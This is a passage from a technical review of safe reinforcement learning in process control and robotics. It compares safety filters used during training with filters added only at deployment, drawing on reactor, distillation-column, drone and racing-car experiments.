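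Li and colleagues also give a smaller penalty to safe actions that make strong control necessary later. At each step, their supervisor computes the least total control effort that would keep the system within its limits over the following steps, and reduces the reward in proportion to that effort. The policy thus learns to stay away from a limit before any correction is necessary, which supporters of enforcing safety during training claim as the main advantage of their approach. Li and colleagues applied the method to a car's active suspension and report no violations during training or validation.

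### How a policy comes to depend on the supervisor

When the simplified reactor is at 9.5 K, the supervisor replaces every proposal warmer than −0.9 with −0.9, so proposals of −0.5, +1 and +2 all lead to the same temperature and the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

In the filtered process, a policy that always proposes +2 at 9.5 K does as well as one that proposes −0.9, so training does not favor the second. The policy may therefore never learn to cool the reactor itself. If an operator then bypasses the supervisor, a proposal of +2 takes the reactor to 11.45 K, and another takes it to 13.6 K, beyond its 12 K limit. The theorem does not rule out such a policy, because its guarantee applies only to the corrected actions.

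Aliasing can also slow learning. If the supervisor counts as part of the policy, the gradient at 9.5 K is zero for all proposals above −0.9, because small changes to them have no effect. If it counts as part of the plant, the algorithm has to learn from data that these proposals are equivalent. According to Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing does more harm in the first case, though suitable changes to training can compensate.

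The common remedy is to reduce the reward in proportion to the size of each correction. The policy then receives less reward for proposing +2 than +1, and no penalty for −0.9, so training moves its proposals back towards the safe range. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't change the highest reward a safe policy can achieve, because the best safe policy can propose its safe actions directly and the supervisor leaves them alone. A policy that is still exploring is penalised when its random variations sometimes cross the limit, and it may learn to stay further from the limit than necessary. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies trained with proportional penalties often did better than those trained with constant penalties or none.

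Even a policy trained with a penalty is not guaranteed to be safe without the supervisor. A plant that uses this arrangement should therefore switch to its fallback controller whenever the supervisor is out of service.

### An early safety layer

Dalal and colleagues used a supervisor during learning in 2018, with a correction so simple that it needed no solver. For each measured quantity $c_i$ with an upper limit $C_i$, such as a temperature, they assumed that the next value is

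$$c_i(x') \approx c_i(x) + g_i(x)^\top u.$$

A small neural network supplies the sensitivities $g_i(x)$, so the model is linear in the action but can vary with the state. They trained it on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. If at most one limit matters at a time, the closest permitted action to a proposal $\hat u$ is

$$u = \hat u - \lambda_i\, g_i(x), \qquad \lambda_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c_i(x) + g_i(x)^\top \hat u - C_i}{g_i(x)^\top g_i(x)}\right),$$

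where $i$ is the limit with the largest $\lambda_i$. The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit. Dividing it by the squared sensitivity gives the multiplier $\lambda_i$, and $\lambda_i\,g_i(x)$ is then the smallest correction that removes this excess.

In four simulated tasks of steering a ball or a spaceship within walls, the policies never broke a limit while learning, in ten runs of each task. This excludes the initial random-action episodes, some of which could end at a limit. The policies also learned faster than those without the correction.

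The model assumes that the measured quantity stays the same when the action is zero, but the simplified reactor heats itself. At 9.5 K, random coolant settings would give the correct sensitivity of 0.5. If the engineer sets the limit at the edge of the safe set, 10 K, the formula changes a proposed action of +2 to +1 and predicts a result of 10 K. The reactor reaches 10.95 K, from which it cannot recover. Adding the 0.95 K of self-heating to the numerator gives an action of −0.9, the same as the action governor's.

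The formula also looks only one step ahead. To deal with inertia, Dalal and colleagues set the limits used in the correction a margin inside the real ones. This can be enough for a ball or a cooling system that responds quickly, but the engineer has to choose the margin without a safe set for checking that it is large enough.

### Control invariant sets on the stirred tank reactor

The most complete version of this approach for process control uses the 100-litre reactor introduced earlier. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023) developed the method for an exact process model in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, and Bo and colleagues extended it to include uncertainty in the longer paper. Both papers assume that engineers have already computed the reactor's safe set. This set shapes the policy's training in a simulator, and a supervisor then uses it to check actions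 online.

In the simulator, the safe set determines the reward, the starting states and what happens after an unsafe action. Every episode starts inside the set, because the policy learns very little from states where no controller can keep the reactor safe. If an action would take the reactor out of the set, the policy receives the penalty and the simulator returns the reactor to its previous state so that the policy can try again.

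This reset works like the waiting in the batch example, except that it pauses time, which only a simulator can do. A policy that kept proposing unsafe actions would collect −1,000 points at every step, the worst possible result, so the best policy in this simulator never proposes an unsafe action. The failures of all twenty trained policies showed that two million training steps did not produce that policy.

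Online, the algorithm applies a proposed action to the reactor if the predicted next state lies in the safe set. Otherwise it retrains the policy on the predicted failure and uses it to propose another action. After a fixed number of attempts, the supervisor takes a safe action from a table prepared in advance. The guarantee depends on the model, the safe set and the table, and retraining only reduces how often the supervisor uses the table.

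To handle uncertainty, the method uses a smaller, robust safe set. From any state in this set, at least one action keeps the reactor inside it under every permitted disturbance. In the simulation, the disturbances were at most 0.1 mol/L in concentration and 2 K in temperature. For each proposed action, the supervisor searches for the disturbance that would take the reactor furthest out of the set, and accepts the action only if the reactor would stay inside under that disturbance.

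The table shows the share of test episodes in which the reactor left the safe set. The right-hand column refers to the smaller set, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Arrangement | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, trained without the safe set | 34.30% | 34.30% |
| Policy alone, trained with the safe set | 8.42% | 6.41% |
| Policy with supervisor and online retraining | 0% | 0% |
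| Same, but without the search for the worst disturbance | – | 0.28% |

The safe set made training far more efficient. Policies trained without it still failed in 14.58% of episodes after five times as much training. But only the supervisor reduced failures to zero, over 10,000 episodes in each case. A supervisor that ignores a known disturbance is not safe, even if its equations are otherwise exact. It failed in 28 episodes (0.28%) because the predicted state was inside the safe set while the actual state was outside.

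Retraining also improved the policy itself. Without the supervisor, the policy had originally failed in 7.91% of episodes. After Bo and colleagues ran it online with retraining and tested it alone again, it failed in 0.02%, or two episodes in 10,000. They don't report whether the online episodes started from the same states as the test episodes. If they did, the result may somewhat overstate the improvement. Two failures in 10,000 episodes of 20 minutes each, or about 139 days of operation, would still be too many for a reactor without a supervisor.

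Bo and colleagues also compared the profit from three policies. They trained the first only to stay in the safe set, the second to convert as much reactant as possible, and the third to do the same while keeping the temperature between 348 and 352 K. All three stayed in the safe set for 500 supervised episodes. The second policy scored 2.2% higher than the first on the economic measure, and the third scored 3.4% higher. Training had evidently not found the best policy, since the third beat the second on the measure the second was trained to maximise, despite having an extra restriction. The theorem guarantees optimal performance only in the limit, and finite training can stop well short of it.

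### The costs of training through a supervisor

A supervisor that is fast enough for a plant can still slow down training in a simulator. Bo and colleagues' search for the worst disturbance took 0.20 seconds on average, which is acceptable when the reactor needs a new action every six seconds. But it would add more than four and a half days to a training run of two million steps, so Bo and colleagues make the search optional in the simulator. Dalal and colleagues' formula avoids this delay only by using a much cruder safety check.

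Training through the supervisor also ties the policy's performance to the limits used in training. If the owner later changes a limit, the policy runs behind a different supervisor from the one it trained with, and the theorem does not cover its performance until it is retrained with the new limit.

A valid supervisor keeps every training episode inside the safe set. This protects the plant, but the policy gains no experience of states outside it, so, unlike a policy trained on large random disturbances, it cannot learn to respond to disturbances that exceed the model error bound. If such a disturbance leaves the supervisor with no safe action, the plant depends on its trip system.

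## Whether the policy is trained on the plant or away from it

The argument for adding a supervisor only at deployment depends on training sending no actions to the plant. It therefore holds for a policy that learns from a simulator or from old plant records, but not for one that explores on the plant itself.

On slow processes, time alone rules out most learning on the plant. Bo and colleagues used two million training steps, which would take 139 days on the stirred tank reactor and 57 years on a distillation column that needs a new action every 15 minutes.

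### A distillation column run by a policy from a simulator

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, has such a column at its plant in Yokkaichi. The column purifies butadiene, and a policy trained in a simulator has controlled two of its valves since 2022. The figures are claims by ENEOS and Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the learning software. The most detailed account, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, is sponsored coverage of a Yokogawa conference.

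Operators used to adjust the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible to heat the column. According to Yokogawa's case study *"A world's first" is now routine*, the staff had tried to automate this with conventional and advanced process control but failed, partly because the weather kept disturbing the column.

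The learning algorithm dates from 2018. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* mentions two earlier trials, on a control training system in 2019 and on a simulator of an entire plant in April 2020. The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR, and went through three phases:

1. Engineers built a dynamic model of the column from plant data, and the policy learned on it. They then checked its actions against plant data and their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
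2. For six months the policy only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
3. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy set the valves itself. It ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the policy worked despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and that steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control. ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

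Safety never depended on the policy alone. Fixed rules limited its actions, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic functions that block or stop equipment under set conditions) stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional control. During the 35 days, some operators phoned a colleague to ask whether to switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

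This supports the premise that a plant can get a useful policy without letting it explore on the equipment. It is weaker evidence for a model-based supervisor, because the accounts describe rule-based limits rather than forecasts of each action's consequences. Fixed limits and a watchful operator may be enough for a column that people used to correct by hand every 15 minutes, but the stirred tank reactor can overshoot its temperature limit within twelve seconds, which would give an operator no time to react.

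Neither Control Global nor the case study reports how often the rules overrode the policy, so it is unclear how much of the safety record is due to the policy itself. The record is also short for judging rare dangers. If problems occur at random, four years without one only rules out, with 95% confidence, an average rate above about three problems every four years.

A policy trained in a simulator can fail on the plant if the simulator is wrong. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes*, a Yokogawa representative claims that the method avoids depending too much on simulator accuracy. The six months of recommendations are better grounds for confidence than this claim, because operators could compare the policy's proposals with the real column before the policy controlled anything. The operators effectively acted as the supervisor, and a computer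 that checked actions against the same simulator would have shared the simulator's errors.

The accounts differ on what happened after the shutdown. The 2023 announcement says that the same control model could remain in use despite modifications to the plant. The case study says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after Yokogawa had revised the model using information on its behaviour and ENEOS's data analyses. If the case study is right, the year of results came mainly from a revised policy, and there is less evidence that the original was robust to plant changes.

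### Learning from recorded data

Some plants have no simulator good enough to train on. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* notes that detailed dynamic models are expensive to build and maintain, and recommends offline reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on the plant's historical records instead. The policy cannot break any limits while it learns because it takes no actions.

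An offline program cannot test its estimates while it learns. Its network may overestimate the value of an action that is missing from the records, such as a high feed rate in a hot reactor, and the policy will then choose that action. A program that learns by trial and error would get a bad result and correct the estimate, but an offline program keeps the error until the policy is running the plant.

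The paper compares two ways to limit this problem. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, good and bad. Implicit Q-learning estimates values only for recorded actions, then trains the policy to copy them, with more weight on the ones that did better than expected.

The test plant was a simulated one-cubic-metre reactor for making a polymer in a reaction that gives off heat. Every half hour, the policy changed the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. It received noisy measurements and no reading of the initiator concentration inside the reactor. Above about 365 K, the reaction runs away. There were three tasks:

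- Startup, from no polymer to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K.
- A grade change down, to 90 kg/m³ at 355 K.
- A grade change up, back to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K.

The "historical" data for each task came from 100 runs of 100 hours, using conventional controllers with 100 random tunings. These data probably cover a wider range of operating conditions than a real plant's records would, because some tunings were aggressive enough to risk a runaway, and no plant owner would try them to collect data.

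At deployment, a second network corrects the policy's actions. It predicts a cost from the state $x$ and action $u$, where the cost is the distance from the two setpoints,

$$c = |e_P| + |e_T|,$$

with $e_P$ the error in polymer concentration and $e_T$ the error in temperature. At every step, the program moves the proposed action $\hat u$ a little in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

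$$u = \hat u - \eta\,\nabla_u \hat c(x,\hat u).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the network's predicted cost and $\eta$ is a step size. The network is *input-convex*, meaning that for any given state the predicted cost is a convex function of the action, so descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum above the global one. The procedure adjusts every action, unlike a supervisor that leaves safe actions alone.

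The table gives the average scores, on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded run for a task and 100 the best.

| | Startup | Grade down | Grade up | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded controllers | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 | 44.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

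The correction greatly improved a weak policy and barely changed a strong one, although it raised the strong policy's worst startup score from 72.7 to 81.1. These results mostly measure control quality. The paper also reports that the corrected cloning policy stayed within safe bounds in every run of the grade change up, but that task lowers the temperature, so it carries less risk of a runaway than the other two tasks.

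#### What a learned cost cannot guarantee

The correction uses no process model, and its cost contains no temperature limit. Suppose the target is 90 kg/m³ at 355 K. A reactor at 355 K with a polymer error of 12 kg/m³ has a cost of 12. A reactor at 365 K with no polymer error has a cost of 10, even though it is on the verge of a runaway. A correction that moves the plant from the first condition towards the second lowers the cost but makes the plant more dangerous.

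Engineers could add a penalty for exceeding a temperature limit, as the paper suggests, but the network would still have to predict the temperature correctly. Convexity ensures only that the network's prediction has no misleading local minimum, not that it is accurate. Here it reduced accuracy, with an average error of 2.20 against 0.47 for an ordinary network trained on the same data. The convex network nevertheless controlled the reactor more steadily. The two networks' slopes for the coolant often had opposite signs, so one would have warmed the jacket where the other would have cooled it. A process engineer would want to know which was right before relying on either near 365 K.

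The learned cost also lacks the predictive safety filter's guarantee that the plant stays within its limits. The polymerisation paper compares its cost to a Lyapunov function, a quantity that provably decreases as the plant runs, but states that the network was not trained to be one. So nothing guarantees that the cost will fall over time, or that a safe action will still exist at the next step.

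Other learned filters have the same weakness. *FAITH* (2026) trains one network to detect unacceptable actions and another to replace them. Its guarantee for the learned filter holds only up to learning errors.

An engineer can still train a policy offline on plant records and put a model-based supervisor behind it. Training then does not put the plant at risk, and the plant has a check that does not depend on what the policy learned. The engineer may even be able to identify the supervisor's linear model from the same records, but gaps in them would then affect both the policy and the supervisor.

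### Learning on the physical system

A policy that learns on the equipment needs protection starting with its first action. Evans, Betz and colleagues tested this in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022) with a racing car one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car. The policy started with random network weights and no practice in a simulator. It received distance readings from a laser scanner and steered ten times a second while the car drove at a constant 2 m/s.

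Their supervisor used a model of the car and a precomputed safe set of positions and headings on the track. If a proposed steering angle would have taken the car out of this set, a conventional controller steered it towards the middle of the track. Each intervention also ended the learning episode and gave the policy a reward of −1. This was the only reward, so the policy learned only to avoid interventions.

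Training took two laps, or about 800 steps, without a crash. The car stopped after every 20 steps to update its network, so training lasted about ten minutes. Evans and colleagues then removed the supervisor, and the policy completed laps on the training track and on a second track it had never driven.

On the training track, the supervised policy, which was trained on the real car, drove 61.6 m per lap, compared with 65.7 m for a policy trained in a simulator. Evans and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning on the real car. But the two policies had different rewards, and the supervised policy's path was also 5.2 m shorter in simulation. The difference in reward may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as training on the real car did.

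Removing the supervisor also removes the guarantee. In separate simulations on four tracks, policies trained with the supervisor and tested without it did better than conventionally trained ones, but on one track they completed only 95% of laps. That is three collisions in 60 laps (three policies with 20 test laps each), which a toy car can survive. In the quadrotor task of *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the safety layer after training reduced the share of safe episodes to zero.

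Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, add a safety penalty to training and prove that, with this penalty, the best policy can be safe without the supervisor. Finite training may not find that policy, however, and there is little reason to risk running a process plant without the supervisor when there is enough time to run it at every step.

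In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) keep the supervisor active during both training and normal operation. They tested this on a laboratory rig that can move in only one way (one degree of freedom). Before training, they use a mathematical model and predictive-control calculations to find every safe combination of state and action. The supervisor then projects each unsafe proposal onto this set, much as the action governor does. The difficult calculation is finished before the rig moves, so the method suits machines that need new commands too quickly for online optimisation.

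Schäfer and colleagues report successful exploration and stable convergence on the hardware, which is evidence that the two-phase arrangement can work outside simulation. However, their rig has only one degree of freedom, so it is far easier to supervise than most plants.

Three of the same researchers also tried a softer approach in *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning in a 1-DoF Helicopter* (Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber, 2026). During training, a physics model simulates a short stretch of the future, and the training program penalises the policy for any violation the model predicts. This substantially reduced violations on a simulated helicopter rig. Reducing violations is not enough when learning on hardware if a single violation can break the machine.

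Without a process model, the supervisor has to be learned from data. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn a dynamics model, a filter and a policy together, and the filter keeps the system away from both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. But such a filter has the least data at the start, when the policy's actions are also at their worst. An engineer who already has a linearised model and a valid error bound can protect the plant from the first step onward.

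### Fine-tuning after deployment

A policy trained in a simulator or on old records will not suit the plant exactly, so its owner may want to continue training it on the plant. This *fine-tuning* has the same risks as any other training on the plant. The policy has to try actions whose results are uncertain, and each update can change its behaviour in states where it used to be safe.

Suppose a policy has learned to hold the simplified reactor at 8 K above its operating point, which takes a coolant setting of −1.6. During fine-tuning, the program happens to choose −0.6 four times in a row while exploring. The temperature rises to 8.5, 9.05, 9.66 and then 10.32 K. Full cooling can no longer stop the rise, and the reactor will eventually exceed its 12 K limit. If the action governor is still active, it leaves the first three settings unchanged but changes the fourth to −1.24, and the temperature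 stops rising at 10 K.

A governor installed for deployment can also supervise learning on the plant without a special training mode, and training and deployment then become one phase. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) presents two alternatives, filtering only after training for efficient training and filtering in both phases for safety throughout. If a policy keeps learning on the plant, only the second is safe there. Engineers can still choose whether to use the governor during earlier training in a simulator, but that choice affects performance and computing time, not the plant's safety.

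Fine-tuning can also repair a policy that is poorly suited to its supervisor. The batch plant's policy earned nothing because it always proposed the forbidden hot route. If it explores during fine-tuning, it will eventually try the cool route, earn 6 and begin to choose it more often. Until then, the plant loses production with every blocked batch. Training in a simulator would have avoided this loss.

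The number of steps limits how much a policy can learn on the plant this way. At 15 minutes per action, the 800 steps that were enough for the model car would take a little over eight days on a distillation column, and the car's task was much simpler. Fine-tuning is therefore more realistic for adjusting a competent policy slightly than for training a new one.

Training on the plant also weakens safety arguments that rest on testing the policy. Jang and colleagues' assessment applies to one fixed policy, as did the six months of operator review at Yokkaichi, and neither could be repeated fast enough for a network that changes every day. The supervisor's guarantee still holds as long as every exploratory action passes through the supervisor and the model error bound remains valid wherever the new policy takes the plant.

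Owners who do not want the policy to change while it controls the plant can collect operating data, revise the policy elsewhere, and test the new version before installing it. Yokogawa says the Yokkaichi policy was revised this way in April 2022. The staff were later working on another version, and planned to return to the one already in use if the new one did not work.

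## What experiments show about adding the supervisor only after training

The batch plant's policy earned nothing behind a supervisor added after training, but neither that example nor the optimality theorem shows how large the loss usually is. Measuring it requires comparing two policies behind the same supervisor, one trained with it and one trained without it. Two experiments with flying robots make this comparison. In the first, training with the supervisor reduced errors by over 40%. In the second, it improved the score by 7% over the policy trained without it, but by only 2% over a policy trained with a simple penalty.

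### A quadrotor under a ceiling

The larger figure comes from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) has to fly a vertical loop of radius 1.5 m in about two seconds, flipping over as it goes. The top of the loop is at 3.5 m but the ceiling is at 3 m, so no safe policy can follow the whole loop. The policy sets the thrust and three rotation rates 50 times a second. At each step, the supervisor simulates two seconds of flight under a fallback controller. It then picks the action closest to the policy's proposal that lets this controller return the drone to a small region known to be safe.

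The experimenters flew 1,000 episodes with each of three arrangements. The errors measure the deviation from the loop.

| Arrangement | Safe episodes | Position error | Velocity error | Attitude error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor only at deployment | 100% | 0.91 m | 1.12 m/s | 0.45 rad |
| Supervisor in training and at deployment | 100% | 0.50 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.26 rad |
| Supervisor in training only | 0% | 0.84 m | 2.11 m/s | 0.85 rad |

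Training through the supervisor reduced the three errors by about 45%, 44% and 41%, but these figures probably overstate the benefit because they come from the policy that tracked best out of ten training runs. Across all ten, the typical errors were 0.59 m, 0.78 m/s and 0.42 rad, which would make the reductions about 35%, 30% and 6%.

The policy trained through the supervisor started as a copy of the original policy and then trained for another 1.5 million steps. No policy received the same extra training without the supervisor, so some of the improvement may come from the additional steps. The original policy's reward also had no term for the ceiling, so the experiment tested a policy that had not been trained to stay below it.

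With the supervisor switched off after training, the drone flew above the ceiling in every episode, peaking 0.49 m above it on average. The loop rises 0.5 m above the ceiling, so the policy had learned to fly about as high as the loop required and to rely on the supervisor to keep the drone below the ceiling.

### The size of the safe set

A supervisor of this kind treats a state as safe only if its fallback controller can recover from it. With a weak fallback controller, the supervisor therefore treats too few states as safe and blocks harmless actions. A hand-designed fallback controller recovered the quadrotor from 60% of the test states, and one trained by reinforcement learning recovered it from 84%. Near the ceiling, the hand-designed controller recovered it from 35.5% of states and the trained one from 69.3%.

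Policies trained through the supervisor with the hand-designed controller had a typical position error of 1.34 m, compared with 0.91 m for the policy that had the better supervisor added only at deployment. Their velocity and attitude errors were also larger. The comparison is rough because the 0.91 m comes from a single policy, but it suggests that a better safe set can reduce errors more than training through the supervisor does. The better safe set also took much less time to obtain, since training the fallback controller took 40 minutes on one graphics processor and training a policy through the supervisor took almost 13 hours.

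The same paper compares eight methods on the quadrotor and on a simpler vehicle called a unicycle. The unicycle has to follow a path that swings 2.5 m to either side while staying within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane. Each method had ten training runs with different random seeds, and each resulting policy ran for 1,000 test episodes.

| Method | Unicycle: sideways error | Unicycle: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error | Quadrotor: safe episodes |
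|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty for violations | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Large penalty for violations | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Lagrangian method | 0.52 m | 30.0% | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.51 m | 64.2% | 10.62 m | 70.0% |
| Shield at deployment only | 0.68 m | 97.8% | 1.99 m | 100% |
| Barrier-function supervisor in both phases | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m | 100% |
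| Supervisor in both phases, hand-designed fallback | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Supervisor in both phases, learned fallback | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

Policies from the two constrained training methods still broke the limits in 30% to 70% of episodes, even though the violation budget was zero. Training with a large penalty worked much better, but those policies kept so far from the limits that they tracked poorly.

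Training with a supervisor evidently cannot make up for flaws in the supervisor itself. Policies trained and deployed with the barrier-function supervisor had larger errors than those with a shield added only at deployment. On the unicycle, the supervisor's safe set was unnecessarily small. On the quadrotor, it could correct only the thrust and not the rotation rates, which the drone needs to recover quickly.

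The shield's errors do not isolate the effect of waiting until deployment, because its policies were trained with a different algorithm and it used its own recovery policy. It also replaced unsafe actions completely, while the supervisor in the last two rows made the smallest possible correction.

### Chattering

Complete replacement can cause chattering, in which the policy keeps proposing an unsafe action and the supervisor keeps stopping it, so the input jumps back and forth. The stable version of the simplified reactor, $x(k+1) = 0.9\,x(k) + 0.5\,u(k)$ with a limit of 8 K, can chatter too if the policy always proposes full heating, +2, and the supervisor replaces every unsafe proposal with full cooling, −2. At 7.95 K, full heating would bring the reactor to 8.15 K, so the supervisor cools it to 6.15 K. The policy then heats it for six steps, back to 7.95 K, and the supervisor cools it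 again.

The coolant setting jumps by 4 K twice in every seven steps, which would wear out a valve, and the reactor temperature averages only about 7.1 K. A supervisor that made the smallest correction would settle at a coolant setting of +1.6 and hold the reactor temperature at 8 K.

In the unicycle experiment, the shielded vehicle repeatedly ran along the edge of the lane and then swerved when the shield intervened. The vehicle left the lane in about 220 of 10,000 episodes, by up to 0.67 m. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* attributes these failures to chattering, but that explanation seems incomplete. The shield had an exact model and accepted only actions from which it could recover, so it should not have failed from a recoverable start, however often it switched.

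The starting states may explain the shield's failures. The experimenters chose states from which the other supervisor's fallback controller could recover, but the shield's recovery policy may not have worked from all of them. On the quadrotor, where every episode started well below the ceiling, the shield never failed.

### Three changes to training

The evidence for a smaller loss is older. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a predictive safety filter on a simulated drone weighing only a few dozen grams. They made three changes to ordinary training:

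- The filter corrects every action during training.
- The reward falls with the squared size of each correction.
- Every episode starts from a state for which the filter can find a safe plan.

The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, within position limits 5% tighter than the path. Each method had five training runs, and the experimenters tested the policies from 100 starting states. A perfect flight would score 250. To measure chattering, they added up how fast the inputs changed:

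$$\sqrt{\sum_k \left\| \frac{u_k - u_{k-1}}{\delta t} \right\|^2},$$

where $\delta t$ is the length of a time step.

| Training | Score without filter | Score with filter | Input changes with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 222.1 | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| Ordinary, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 222.2 | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| All three changes, correction weight 1 | 31.2 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| All three changes, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |

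Adding the filter to an ordinary policy lowered its score by about 10%. When training included a small penalty for violations, the drop was about 5%. The filtered policy then scored within 2% of the best policy trained through the filter, and the 3.8-point difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 14 points. The penalty also removed most of the chattering and did not require the filter during training.

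The correction weight strongly affected how much the policy depended on the filter. At a weight of 1, the policy was almost useless without the filter. At 10, its average score was the same with and without the filter, although it still broke some limits when it flew without it.

Tests on the real drone are closer to process control, because the filter used a linear model identified from earlier flights. Over five flights per method, the ordinary policy scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, an ordinary policy with a penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and the best policy trained with all three changes scored 316.1. Training through the filter therefore improved the score by 20% over the ordinary policy without a penalty, but by only 1.4% over the one with a penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gain over the unpenalised policy was larger than in simulation because the filter had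 a larger safety margin on the real drone.

Training through the filter made each simulated step about five times slower. The policy passed a score of 200 in 40% as many steps, so it needed about twice the computing time in this fast simulator. In the slower simulator used for the real drone, the filter added about 14% to the time for each step. An engineer with a slow, detailed plant simulator would therefore be more likely to save time by training through the filter.

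### Safe training without a loss of performance

The experiments in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* test the theorem that training through a good supervisor does not reduce final performance. They use two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tests for safe reinforcement learning. In the first, a simulated car drives to a target between pillars. In the second, it circles as fast as possible inside a square wall. Each method had five training runs of 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

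One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by its fallback policy, and accepted the action if the car could still come to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in any training run. The resulting policies scored at least as well as those from Constrained Policy Optimization and ordinary soft actor-critic, and were clearly the best on the circling task. A second filter, which used a network's estimate of whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

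These results support the theorem, but they don't show how much is lost by adding the filter only at deployment, because no policy was trained without the filter and then run with it. The car also has an unusually convenient fallback because it is safe once it has stopped, whereas a reactor full of hot reactants does not become safe if left alone.

### When a penalty is enough

An earlier and much larger experiment favours training with a penalty and no supervisor. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, with ten random seeds for each arrangement. The three simulated tasks were balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions, with a linear model of the spacecraft. The researchers tested each final policy 100 times, with and without the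 supervisor.

How much the policies depended on the supervisor varied by task. One test of two-dimensional docking used an on-policy learning algorithm and a supervisor that switched to a backup controller. Policies trained without a penalty for interventions docked successfully 92% of the time with the supervisor and 34% without it. For policies trained with the penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, the penalised policies succeeded about 90% of the time with or without the supervisor. On the pendulum task, policies showed no dependence on the supervisor.

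Hamilton and colleagues judged training with a penalty for violations and no supervisor to be the most effective arrangement overall. In two-dimensional docking, policies trained this way worked equally well with and without a supervisor, which is what an engineer who adds one later would want. However, the ranking is based on performance without a supervisor, so it is less informative about a plant that always keeps one running. If exploration has to be safe, they recommend training with the supervisor active and a penalty for interventions.

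Hamilton and colleagues also found that many earlier comparisons were unfair to ordinary reinforcement learning. Some gave only the safe methods easier starting states or more careful tuning. When they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

The small-drone comparison has a similar problem, because only the policies trained with all three changes always started from states that the filter had checked. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that starting from checked states markedly improved learning. An engineer who trains in simulation without filtering actions can still use the filter to choose starting states, and may get part of the benefit that way.

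### Safe actions that lead nowhere

Performance can suffer even without chattering because, as Gros and colleagues showed, the closest safe action is not always the best one. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) uses the task of parking a simulated car in any of four places. The policy is multi-modal, meaning that at each step it offers several candidate manoeuvres with different weights, in this case one manoeuvre for each place. Jun and Joa trained it without a supervisor.

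In 50 of 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the manoeuvres that initially had the highest weights. A conventional predictive filter followed the manoeuvre with the highest weight, so the car stopped near the wall and never parked, though it never crashed. Jun and Joa's filter considers all four candidate manoeuvres together and searches for a safe trajectory that the policy rates as likely overall. With this filter, the car parked in 48 of the 50 scenarios when the planning horizon was one second, and in all 50 when it was two seconds.

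Both filters worked with the same policy, so the difference came from how they chose among safe trajectories. A better supervisor may therefore remove some of the loss that engineers blame on adding one late, without retraining. However, without the wall and with the longer horizon, the conventional filter parked in all 50 scenarios and earned a slightly higher return than Jun and Joa's filter, 382 against 360. Their filter also lacks a guarantee of recursive feasibility, although it had no collisions in these tests.

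#### A bound on the loss

Jun and Joa also derive a limit on how much return a supervisor can cost. Let $R$ be the policy's expected discounted return without the supervisor and $R_{\text{s}}$ its return with it. The loss satisfies

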